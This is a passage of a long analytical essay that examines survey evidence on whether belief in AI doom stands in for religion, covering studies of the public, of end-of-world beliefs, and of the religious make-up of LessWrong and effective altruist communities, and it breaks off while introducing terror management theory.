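*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study that the website Clearer Thinking ran with 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated how much 16 issues concerned them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The issues included low-quality AI content, weaponised drones and superintelligence. A short definition described superintelligence as an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. About half the participants also read a longer description, which ended with the possibility that an out-of-control superintelligence could destroy all life on earth.

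The researchers averaged each person's 16 ratings into a score for overall concern and tested whether 12 characteristics predicted it. Religiosity did not, and neither did age, education, politics or self-rated knowledge of AI. Being a woman predicted greater concern (β = 0.25, p = 0.008), as did spirituality (β = 0.12, p = 0.003), meaning a sense of connection to something sacred, with or without a religion. These coefficients are probably in points on the 0-to-4 scale, since a standardised coefficient of 0.25 in a sample this size would have had a far smaller p-value. Together, the 12 characteristics explained 8% of the variance, so they were poor predictors of how worried a person was.

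Because religiosity and spirituality went into the same calculation, the null result for religiosity is easy to misread. Suppose that concern about AI correlates at 0.20 with spirituality and at 0.10 with religiosity, and that religiosity and spirituality correlate with each other at 0.50. The standardised coefficient for religiosity is then

β = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.

In this invented case religious people do worry more about AI than others, but only because they tend to be more spiritual.

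Holding spirituality constant helps test the substitution hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis might expect substitution mainly among people who are spiritual but not religious, because they still feel drawn to something larger but have no religion to meet that need. Among equally spiritual people, the less religious should then worry more about AI, so the coefficient for religiosity should be negative. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of that kind. With about 400 people, it could have missed a small one, and overall concern about AI covers much besides existential risk.

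For individual issues, the study lists only significant correlations stronger than 0.15 in either direction. Four issues, including superintelligence, had such a correlation with spirituality or religiosity.

| Concern | Correlation with spirituality | Correlation with religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised AI drones | 0.25 | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |
| Relationships with AI | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Superintelligence | 0.20 | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |
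| AI suffering | 0.16 | 0.16 |

More spiritual people were thus somewhat more worried about superintelligence, while any link with religiosity was too weak to be listed. The strongest correlation with religiosity in the alien studies was −0.27, and a link that strong would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of 403. A correlation of −0.16, the weakest in those studies, could have fallen below the threshold by chance.

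Clearer Thinking tested nearly 200 such correlations, so a few could look significant by chance. The link between spirituality and superintelligence had a p-value of 0.0001, and 200 tests would produce an average of only 0.02 results that extreme by chance. The link between religiosity and concern about AI suffering (p = 0.002) is less certain, because the same number of tests would produce an average of 0.4 results that extreme by chance.

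Spirituality had about the same correlation with concern about people falling in love with chatbots as with concern about existential risk from AI, and a higher one with concern about drones. Travis M. tentatively suggests that the result for spirituality reflects a disposition towards moral or existential questions, but these correlations give little reason to think that such a disposition draws people to existential threats in particular.

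Much of the explanation may be that some people worry more about everything to do with AI. The ratings of all 16 issues correlated positively with each other, at 0.48 on average, so someone who was very concerned about plagiarism was probably also concerned about superintelligence. In a factor analysis (a method for finding the few underlying dimensions behind many answers), one general factor accounted for about half the variance. This doesn't show that people have a single deep attitude to AI, because every item asked about concern on the same scale, and people who habitually pick high numbers would also produce a general factor.

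A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If one factor accounts for half the variance, a typical concern correlates with it at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Since all the characteristics together explain 8% of overall concern, spirituality can't correlate with overall concern at much more than 0.28, the square root of 0.08. Multiplying the two gives

0.71 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20,

which is the observed correlation between spirituality and concern about superintelligence. So general unease could account for all of it, though only if spirituality does nearly all the predictive work in the model. Gender does some of that work, so part of the link may well be specific to superintelligence. A proper test would check whether spiritual people still worry more about superintelligence than others who are equally worried about the remaining 15 issues.

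In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (2025), Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues asked 159 Americans about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes able to improve itself. Each improvement could make the AI better at producing the next one, so some people expect the change to be sudden and hard to control. Someone can expect a singularity without expecting doom or utopia. Of the participants, 45% described themselves as not at all religious.

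More religious participants tended to expect worse consequences from a singularity (ρ = 0.21, p < 0.01). They also tended to fear it more, but that correlation was not statistically significant (ρ = 0.15, p ≈ 0.06). The difference between the two correlations could easily be chance in a sample this small, so they don't show that religious people expect bad consequences without fearing them. Religiosity was barely correlated with expecting good consequences (0.04) or with attitudes to AI in general (0.07).

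The fear scale is more relevant to AI existential risk than the scale of bad consequences. Its seven items included concern that AI would surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable, and fear for future generations. The scale of bad consequences had four items, including one about loneliness, and a respondent could score fairly high on it while expecting humanity to survive.

These correlations don't control for other variables. Coelho and colleagues deliberately recruited people with and without programming skills, and those without such skills also expected worse consequences (ρ = 0.16). If programmers are less religious, as Jackson and colleagues' New Zealand data suggest, the difference between programmers and everyone else may explain some of the link with religiosity.

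Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with substitution as strong as that for belief in aliens. With 159 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between religiosity and fear of AI runs from about −0.01 to 0.30, well above the correlation of −0.16 for belief in aliens.

### Worry is a poor guide to belief in extinction

None of these studies asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Palm and colleagues' nearest item was about robots becoming sentient or conscious. Some people will have had danger in mind when they answered it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of American adults surveyed in the same month agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Others may have just found the idea creepy. Palm and colleagues also combined this item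 with seven others, so their coefficient mostly reflects worries about things like scams and jobs.

The difference between worrying about AI and expecting it to cause extinction would matter less in surveys if the same people generally did both. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested how closely the two are related in a poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It asked about them separately because it thought an earlier YouGov question, on how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, was ambiguous. Someone who answers "very concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it a lot.

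An estimated 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought this about the next ten years. But 72% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. People who expected extinction tended to worry more, but expecting AI to do more harm than good was a stronger predictor of worry. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, even for people who believe humanity may end.

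The poll is old for this subject, and the percentages have probably changed. The gap between worry and belief has probably lasted longer, because it concerns how people respond to remote possibilities. So religious people could worry more about AI in general and still be less likely to expect extinction.

Even a poll that asked about extinction directly and sorted the answers by religion would need to account for age. Rethink Priorities found that older people were less likely to expect extinction from AI, so churchgoers might appear less likely to expect it merely because they are older on average.

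The form of the question can also mislead in the other direction. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. But Democrats were much more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. Republicans are more religious on average, so a question like this could make religious people appear to take AI more seriously merely because they take climate change less seriously.

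A study's label also may not match what it measures. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano measured "p(doom)" views among 402 Americans with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad". Most participants disagreed, but a person could agree with that statement without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

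Substitution implies that less religious people worry more about superintelligence, but neither Clearer Thinking nor Coelho and colleagues found that they do. A defender of substitution could use the gap between worry and belief to argue that religious people may worry about what AI does to human relationships and dignity while nonreligious people worry about extinction, and that general surveys mostly measure the first kind of worry. The Clearer Thinking results are at least compatible with this, since religiosity was associated with concern about AI relationships and had no comparable link with concern about superintelligence. However, the lack of a positive link doesn't show that less religious people worry more.

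The surveys make it implausible that a secular public has broadly replaced fear of God with fear of AI. If that were happening on any scale, nonreligious people should be more fearful of AI on at least some of these measures, unless opposing influences cancelled out the difference. Religion itself could be one such influence. Some churches teach their members to expect the end of the world and others hardly mention it, so a single scale of religiosity may combine people with very different reasons to believe, or to doubt, that AI will bring it about.

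## Religious and secular expectations of the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, followed by a survey of 1,409 American adults. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan for the survey in advance. They asked people what they expect to happen to the world, which scales of religiosity don't measure. Their questions covered the end of the world from any cause, so they did not measure belief in AI doom. Their results bear on the more basic question of whether people without religion expect an apocalypse as much as believers do.

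### Five dimensions of belief

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that earlier research had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues suspected that this lumped together very different beliefs. They used the pilot studies to develop the 25-item End of World Beliefs Scale, which measures five dimensions. The example statements in the last column below are invented and do not come from the scale.

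| Dimension | What it measures | A statement that a high scorer might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | "The world will end before I die." |
| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | "People will destroy the world themselves." |
| Divine cause | Whether a divine or supernatural force will bring it about | "God will decide when the world ends." |
| Personal control | How much influence a person feels they have over it | "What I do affects how the end turns out." |
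| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | "What comes afterwards will be better than this." |

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years would score high on closeness and human cause, and very low on divine cause and valence. An evangelical who expects Christ to return within twenty years might score just as high on closeness, but also high on divine cause and valence. If a survey's only question were whether the end is near, both could give the same answer.

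### Who expects the end, and what they mean by it

Nearly one in three of the 1,409 Americans in Billet and colleagues' sample agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Baptist Standard's *End of the world?* (2009) reported that only 11% of 1,600 people agreed with the statement "I believe that the world will end in my lifetime" in a LifeWay Research survey that year. Americans may have become gloomier since then. But Billet and colleagues recruited for religious diversity, and their result would overstate the national figure if the most apocalyptic groups made up a larger share of their sample than of the country.

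Nonreligious respondents thought the end was further away than any religious group did, saw very little role for God in it and did not expect anything good to come of it. Among Christian groups, evangelical Protestants scored highest on the end's closeness, God's role in causing it and how good it would be, while Muslims had the highest average scores across all five dimensions, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Most people in every group thought humans would play a part, and the nonreligious scored about the same as everyone else on human cause. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, older respondents generally held these beliefs less strongly, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

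People can also tell a pollster that the world is ending without acting on it. In May 2012 Ipsos found that one in seven people around the world believed the end was near, and 8% named December 2012, when the Mayan calendar reset. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay, and concludes that they weren't really believers. Some of the one in three Americans probably aren't either. By the same test, someone who gives up a career to work on AI risk does believe in it.

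Respondents also meant different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and some the physical destruction of the Earth. People give much lower estimates when asked about extinction itself. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, for the chance of human extinction this century, and the median answer in both was 5%. Only about 7% in each sample said that extinction in the next hundred years would be a good outcome. So the evangelicals and Muslims who look forward to the end of the world presumably have something other than extinction in mind.

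### Expecting the end and taking risks seriously

In the main survey, Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five categories of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. These measures included devoting 10% of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

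People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. That counts against the common idea that people who expect the end give up on the future. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures, perhaps because they see resisting a divine plan as futile or unnecessary.

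However, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of how people perceive climate risk, describes the evidence linking end-times belief to views on climate as mixed.

The end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15), much stronger than any link between religiosity and concern about AI in the general surveys. This may be partly because the questions overlap, since believing that humans will destroy the world is close to believing that nuclear war and AI are severe risks. Learning about the risks could also lead to the belief, as someone who reads a lot about nuclear war may conclude that the end is near.

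People who expected good to come of the end of the world tolerated more risk, but they also gave more support to extreme measures for preventing it, which puzzled the researchers. Controlling for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not remove the effect. Perhaps some respondents like the idea of drastic change, whether it comes from God or a revolution.

All these results concern global risks in general. Only the technological category included AI, and it also covered disinformation, so a participant who rated its risks as severe may have been thinking of fake news. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 280 people were in the technological condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17. If the six religious groups were also equal in size, only about 47 of the 280 were nonreligious, and a correlation among them would have to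 be about 0.40 to have the same chance of detection. The technological condition could therefore provide little evidence about how secular people in particular think about AI.

### A secular apocalypse without redemption

Nonreligious people did not score higher than religious people on the belief that humans will cause the end of the world, and they thought the end was further off. If an expected catastrophe took the place of religion, they should have scored higher, because a human-caused apocalypse would make up for the missing divine one.

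The gap in how close the two groups think the end is provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Believers can expect the world to end through God or through human action, while most unbelievers can expect only the second. Some gap would therefore appear even if both groups thought a human-caused catastrophe equally likely. The result for a human-caused end is harder to explain away, because secular people can believe in that kind of catastrophe too.

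We can learn little from either result about people who have organised their lives around AI risk, because there are far too few of them to shift the average for nonreligious Americans.

The result for valence poses a different problem for the hypothesis. Belief in a religious end of the world is supposed to comfort people because of what comes after it, but nothing comparable follows human extinction. Torres (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 58% of white evangelicals said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. For these people a near end is good news, because they expect the dead to rise and God to put the world right.

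The usual counter-argument is that belief in an AI utopia restores the hope of redemption. According to Brennan, many safety advocates think advanced AI will either kill everyone or abolish disease and death. This gives them a part to play in averting a catastrophe and a paradise to hope for, which looks a lot like a religious story about the last days. The survey doesn't rule out this argument, because a nonreligious respondent who expects an AI utopia may not think of it as the end of the world, and could give a gloomy answer about the end while being very hopeful about AI.

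But in the Christian story the catastrophe comes before the paradise, so wars and plagues can be signs that paradise is on its way, whereas in the AI story doom and utopia are alternatives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can put the chance of utopia as high as 80%, but someone who puts extinction at 90% has at most 10% left for everything else. Bad news about AI safety is therefore also bad news about utopia. If the hope of utopia comforts people, the comfort should fade as p(doom) rises, and those most convinced of doom should get the least of it. The counter-argument therefore works best for people who take doom seriously but think it unlikely, and poorly for AI doom belief in the strict sense.

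### Whether Billet's study tested coping

In the interview with DW, Billet said that people who believe they have a role to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. "There's evidence that these beliefs help us cope with an uncertain world," he added.

His own survey did not test this. It measured how much risk people were willing to accept, and those who felt some personal control over the end, or expected good to come of it, accepted more. But people can accept a risk and still lose sleep over it. To show that a belief helps people cope, researchers would have to find that it lowers their distress, and this survey could not show cause and effect because it measured everything at one time. In an earlier version of the paper's abstract, Billet and colleagues mentioned "passive comfort" only as one effect that others had hypothesised.

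Billet also told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do. Any comfort in expecting the end seems to depend on what else a person believes about it. According to PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin found in five studies that people who firmly believe in an immortal soul are more able to accept end-of-the-world scenarios. Most people who expect AI to cause extinction presumably lack that protection.

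The thesis *Eschatology and Religiosity Among Christians* surveyed 226 mostly Christian students. Those with stronger beliefs about the end times reported more hope but also more anxiety about death.

### Why some believers rule out extinction

Religious people are more likely to expect the end of the world soon, but they may be less likely to expect human extinction. The theological reason, according to Torres, is that Christianity and Islam teach that every person has an immortal soul and that God will resurrect the dead. On the most common interpretations, humanity is then divided forever between heaven and hell, so it never ceases to exist. Torres, who now calls the AI movements a secular religion, worried in 2017 that believers would dismiss the danger of extinction because they believed on religious grounds that it could not happen.

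Some survey evidence supports this. Tonn (2009), in *Beliefs about human extinction*, surveyed almost 600 people online, and 45% believed that humans would become extinct. In a regression that included several other characteristics, self-described secular people were more likely to believe this than self-described Protestants. Belief was also more likely among older people, people who thought humanity had little control over its future, and people who thought about the future more and could imagine it better. Torres quotes Tonn as concluding that Christians "overwhelmingly do not believe that humans will become extinct". Tonn (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, also described Christians as more optimistic and less worried about the future, but the two papers probably draw on the same respondents, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

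The survey was not about AI or the near future. Many of those who expected extinction thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it 5,000 or more years away. A biologist who knows that nearly every species eventually dies out would have answered yes without feeling dread. The survey did not include Muslims, and Torres infers their views from Islamic doctrine. Not every Christian takes Christian doctrine literally, or applies it when filling in a questionnaire.

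Even so, a doctrine like this could make nonreligious people more likely than religious people to believe in AI doom, even if unmet needs played no part. Suppose half of a population is religious, half is nonreligious, and everyone hears the same arguments about AI. The arguments persuade none of the 80% of religious people who think God has ruled out extinction, but they persuade 10% of everyone else, who all think extinction is possible. Then 10% of the nonreligious come to believe in AI doom, but only 2% of the religious do (10% of the remaining 20%). The correlation between being religious and believing in AI doom is about −0.17.

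That correlation is slightly stronger than the weakest of those between religiosity and belief in aliens (−0.16), which Routledge and colleagues explained by a need for meaning. In this invented population nobody is looking for meaning, and the nonreligious are more likely to hold the belief only because they have one fewer reason to reject it.

Nonreligious people may find an AI utopia more attractive than religious people do because they are less likely to object to altering humans with technology, whether or not they miss having a heaven. Torres cites a 2016 Pew survey in which the most religious Americans were the most likely to say that brain implants, gene editing and synthetic blood would cross a line that people should not cross.

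Researchers could separate this explanation from substitution in two ways. They could ask about a disaster that kills 90% of humanity as well as one that kills everybody. The doctrine rules out only extinction, so if it explains the gap between religious and nonreligious people, the gap should mostly disappear for the 90% disaster. They could also compare former believers with people who never had a religion. Neither group believes that God has ruled out extinction, so the doctrinal explanation, unlike substitution, predicts no difference between them.

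The wording of a survey could reverse the result. Torres mentions fringe Christians who identify AI as a possible manifestation of the Antichrist. They would say yes if asked whether AI will help bring about the end of the world, but no if asked whether it will cause human extinction, because they believe God will not allow that.

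## Religious belief among people most concerned about AI risk

The critics are writing about particular communities, including LessWrong, the forum where Roko's Basilisk appeared. LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias. About four in ten of LessWrong's survey respondents have read nearly all of the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many also read Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and about a quarter call themselves effective altruists.

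In surveys of LessWrong users, about nine in ten say they are atheist or agnostic, and most of them grew up in religious families. That fits the substitution hypothesis, but it also fits the explanation that the forum attracts young men who work with computers. To separate the two, it would help to know whether the least religious users, or those who left a religion, give higher probabilities of doom than the rest, but there is little evidence on this.

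### Many readers don't put AI first

People who read LessWrong don't necessarily believe in AI risk. In the 2024 survey, 24% of respondents said they belonged to the AI alignment community (people concerned with making AI pursue the goals humans intend), 29% said they "sorta" did, and 47% said they didn't. A year earlier, the organiser asked users for the best and worst things about the site, and AI content was a common answer to both. The organiser himself skips most posts about AI.

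The forum's users haven't always ranked AI as the greatest danger either. When asked in 2012 which catastrophe was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity, 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, placing it third behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). The figure for AI would presumably be much higher now, but the 2012 result is useful because the forum was already overwhelmingly atheist by then.

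Effective altruists disagree about how much AI matters. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a survey in which AE Studio, a technology company, questioned about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. On average, they considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 25% agreed that effective altruism should focus mainly on the very long-term future, and about 45% disagreed.

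Researchers from Rethink Priorities, who run the larger Effective Altruism Survey, disputed this picture. They had answers from more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. The results differ partly because one survey let respondents call every cause "very promising", while Rethink Priorities asked something closer to how they would divide up money, so they couldn't put every cause first. I would trust the larger survey more on priorities, though a sizeable minority of its respondents think AI gets too much attention.

 

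Effective altruists include both people who expect AI to threaten humanity and people who buy malaria nets, so a single figure for how religious they are would combine the two groups. Comparing the groups would be a fairly good test of whether belief in AI doom replaces religion, because they belong to the same movement and differ mainly in what they think matters most. If it does replace religion, the AI group should contain more people who have left a faith.

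Readers of Astral Codex Ten are a looser group still. In its 2025 survey, 13% identified as rationalists or "Less Wrongers" and 12% as effective altruists, while about half rejected each label. The survey also shows that a community's most vocal members can be unrepresentative. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that comments under posts about crime seemed full of demands for harsh punishment, yet 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Critics who infer the psychological needs of AI risk believers from the most dramatic forum posts could be misled in the same way.

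### What LessWrong users say about God

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong users on and off since 2009. Anyone who sees the link can take part, so the respondents are not a random sample of users. In 2023 the survey was open for 32 days and drew 558 responses, three quarters of them through LessWrong and 17% through the chat service Discord. In 2024 it drew 279. Active users are probably over-represented, since 27% of the 2024 respondents had written at least one post that the site's moderators tagged for the front page.

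| Year | Responses | Atheist and not spiritual | Atheist but spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 73.5% | 9.9% |
| 2022 | 186 | 70.5% | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 558 | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 279 | 64.4% | 13.5% |

In 2023 another 13.7% were agnostic and about 6% were theists (3.7% "committed" and 2.4% "lukewarm"). In 2024, 10.9% were agnostic and 9.1% were theists. The change between those two years is small enough to be chance. The share of atheists who aren't spiritual has fallen by nine points since 2011. That is more than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size, but these surveys drew different volunteers each time, fewer than 200 of them in *2022 Survey Results*.

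LessWrong became much more focused on AI during this period, but its respondents did not become more atheist, which suggests that they were mostly atheists for reasons that had little to do with AI. The ways people find the forum also suggest this. In 2024 the most common was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter, through which 22% of respondents arrived. One of the blogs that sent readers to LessWrong was called Common Sense Atheism. A forum for people who want better evidence for their beliefs would probably attract many atheists even if nobody there mentioned AI.

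The organisers also ask respondents how likely it is that God exists. The median answer was 1% in both 2023 and 2024. The 2024 mean was 14%, and a quarter of respondents answered 20% or more, which seems high for a group that is 78% atheist.

One reason may be the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computer program running in some larger world. The median respondent in 2024 gave it a probability of 15%. Early surveys defined God as a supernatural creator of the universe, and some users pointed out that whoever programmed a simulation might fit this definition. Someone can therefore assign God a 20% probability without praying or expecting an afterlife. The median probability for revealed religion was 0.0001%, and those answers are easier to interpret.

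"Atheist" does not always mean "without religion" either. Several users have asked which answer a Buddhist who believes in no god should choose, and one suggested "atheist but spiritual". In 2023, 14 respondents named Buddhism as their religion, compared with 24 who named a form of Christianity. A practising Buddhist who ticks "atheist" already has a religion, so it would be a mistake to count that person as needing a substitute.

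The 2024 survey also let people write in a religious denomination, and one person wrote in AI. The answer may have been a joke, since 83 others used the same question to say that they weren't religious but wanted to click a button. People can treat something as a religion without calling it one, but the respondents don't see themselves as doing so.

The next edition, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), was open until at least 7 January 2026. It invites people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent" to take part as a comparison group, which would help because these surveys rarely include anyone outside the community.

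The Effective Altruism Survey includes a question about religion only in some years, alternating it with questions about politics and diet. Its researchers reported relatively little change in the answers between 2019 and 2022. Support for work on AI and other long-term risks was growing in the movement, but religious belief doesn't seem to have fallen markedly. If most members were already nonreligious, however, it had little room to fall.

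### How much of the gap is about AI?

LessWrong respondents are far less religious than Americans in general. White evangelicals, white mainline Protestants and white Catholics together made up 38% of Americans in 2025, according to the research organisation PRRI (2026). At least 18 of the 279 LessWrong respondents in 2024, or about 6%, named any Christian denomination. Only 135 respondents lived in the United States, but even if all 18 Christians were among them, they would make up just 13% of that group.

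A fair comparison would be with young male graduates in computing who don't read LessWrong, rather than with the general public. The median respondent was 31, 92% were recorded as male at birth, about 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 58% worked in or studied computing. Since women tend to be more religious than men, a group with so few women would be less religious than the public regardless of its views on AI.

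Youth and university education alone don't explain why so many LessWrong respondents are atheist or agnostic. In the LessWrong survey, 89% were, compared with 14% of the 537 American students in Routledge and colleagues' largest survey of belief in aliens. Those students were probably more religious than students elsewhere in the country, but the difference would have to be very large to explain a 75-point gap.

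Working with computers could explain much more. In Jackson and colleagues' New Zealand survey, the odds of believing in God were 45% lower in jobs one standard deviation above average on programming. If half the people in an average job believe, about 35% would believe in the more technical job (odds of 0.55 to 1 instead of 1 to 1). At 9%, the share of theists on LessWrong would still be 26 points lower.

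But most jobs involve no programming, so a professional programmer may be well over one standard deviation above average. If the pattern held as far as three standard deviations, the odds of believing would be 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 to 1, so about 14% would believe and the gap would be only five points. Occupation might therefore account for between about a third of the original 41-point gap and nearly all of it, depending on an extrapolation that the New Zealand data may not support. Also, 42% of LessWrong respondents neither work in nor study computing.

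Some gap in religious belief probably remains, because LessWrong selects for an interest in scepticism as well as for a technical education. Someone who argues that belief in AI risk replaces religion would have to explain this remaining gap by unmet needs. Belief in AI doom alone can't explain it, since nearly half the respondents don't consider themselves part of the AI alignment community.

### Religious families, atheist children

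Belief in AI risk is most plausible as a substitute for religion among people who have lost a faith, so upbringing matters more here than current belief. In 2023, 24.5% of LessWrong respondents said their families were committed theists when they were growing up, and 35.8% said lukewarm theists. In 2024, the figures were 29.7% and 33.0%. Only 9% of the 2024 respondents were theists themselves, so at least half of all respondents that year must have moved away from their family's belief in God.

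In countries where most parents believe in God, most atheists will have had parents who believed in God, including atheists who never think about AI. The family backgrounds of LessWrong's atheists would therefore suggest that they are missing religion only if they were more likely to come from religious homes than other atheists of the same age and education. The opposite may be true, since 18% of the 2024 respondents grew up in families that were atheist and not spiritual, which seems high for a group whose median age is 31 and half of whom are American.

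The question also covers the family's views, not the respondent's own. A respondent with committed parents may have stopped believing at seven without much regret, and one with lukewarm parents may have been devout. Someone whose parents went to church only at Christmas probably had less to lose than Torres did on leaving evangelical Christianity. Substitution is therefore most plausible for an unknown share of the 30% from committed families.

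### Do the least religious expect doom?

The most direct test is to compare the p(doom) of community members who are religious, used to be, or never were. Comparing people within the community would remove much of the difference in education, interests and exposure to arguments about AI risk that makes LessWrong hard to compare with the public.

Scott Alexander, who ran the early LessWrong surveys, came closest to this in 2011, when he looked at which beliefs went together. Respondents who thought existential risk was high were more likely to believe in global warming and in aliens, and to think their IQ was above the group's average. The link with aliens, which puzzled him, had also appeared in the previous survey.

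LessWrong respondents were estimating the chance that intelligent life exists elsewhere. Routledge's theory leaves out this kind of scientific curiosity, so the correlation with belief in aliens is not clear evidence of substitution, even though Routledge also used that belief as his example. One user described a logical link between aliens and existential risk. If intelligent life is common and yet we never hear from it, perhaps civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can make contact. The correlation with global warming may simply mean that some people take scientists' warnings more seriously than others do. The existential risks in question were also not specifically about AI.

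Later LessWrong surveys have the same limitation. They include questions on religion, family religion and the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity, but that catastrophe could be a pandemic or a nuclear war. One user also complained that the catastrophe question contained two negatives. Its published median was 65% in 2023 and 30% in 2024, when the organiser labelled the question "fixed". The 2023 figure may well be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so an analyst who combined the two years without checking could get the result backwards.

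The 2024 sample is also too small for reliable comparisons by religious belief or family background. Answers to the catastrophe question had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so the averages for the 25 theists and 214 atheists would have to differ by about 18 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the 171 respondents from theist families with the 49 from non-spiritual atheist families would require a difference of about 14 points. The organiser's analysis of the 2024 data examined whether experience in the community makes people better reasoners, and did not relate religion to the risk of catastrophe.

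The Astral Codex Ten survey is much larger. Of its 5,975 respondents in 2025, about 5,500 agreed to have their answers made public. If a tenth of them were religious and their estimates of risk varied as much as those on LessWrong, a difference of about four points between religious and other respondents would be large enough to detect. Alexander's summary of the results doesn't cover religion or AI risk, but he published the data for others to analyse and planned to write more about it over the following year.

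A useful analysis would need each person's current religion, religious upbringing and estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction. The public file gives ages only to the nearest ten years, which is enough to control roughly for age. It leaves out some political questions, so ruling out politics as a confounder might be harder.

Although few in number, religious LessWrong users could help test the idea that belief in AI risk substitutes for religion. Twenty respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey and eleven in 2024 were committed theists. They may not all worry about AI, but they have chosen to spend time on a forum that discusses it constantly. If they gave much lower p(doom) estimates than atheist respondents, that would fit substitution, but it would also fit the doctrine that God will not let humanity die out. If their estimates were similar, substitution would be a poor explanation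 of their belief in AI risk, because they already have a religion. The obvious alternative is that they found the arguments convincing, which could then also be true of the atheists.

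## Fear of death as a cause of belief in AI doom

Epstein's argument about anxiety over life and death implies that knowing they will die could draw people to beliefs about AI, whether or not they ever had a religion. Terror management theory, a well-developed theory tested in hundreds of experiments, supports this idea. None of those experiments appears to have measured belief in AI doom, though, and large replications have cast doubt on the method they used. It is also unclear why expecting everyone to die would help people cope with death.

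### From Becker to terror management theory

Sigmund Freud thought that people could not really fear death, since no living person has experienced it, and that the apparent fear masked other troubles, often from childhood. Ernest Becker disagreed in his 1970s book *The Denial of Death*. According to EBSCO's *Death anxiety (thanatophobia)*, he held that the fear of death is real, always present, and the basis of most, if not all, other fears.

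In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory, which experiments could test. It holds that people cling to worldviews and self-esteem partly to manage their fear of death. *Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists’ Perceptions of Meaning* (Soenke, Vail and Greenberg, 2022) describes a worldview as a set of beliefs, standards and values that makes the world seem orderly and offers some kind of permanence. The permanence can be literal, such as a soul that lives on after death, or symbolic, such as work or a country that outlasts the person. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* gives the example of a park that bears the family's name.

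In this theory, self-esteem is a person's sense of living up to the standards of their worldview. For example, a Christian who keeps the commandments can hope for heaven, and a physicist who does good work can hope that later physicists will build on it.

The theory's main prediction is the mortality salience hypothesis. If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them need it more and defend it harder. The worldview doesn't have to be religious. Soenke and colleagues cite one experiment in which American students who had thought about death preferred a pro-American essay to a critical one, and another in which science students favoured evolution over intelligent design more strongly.

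### How a standard experiment works

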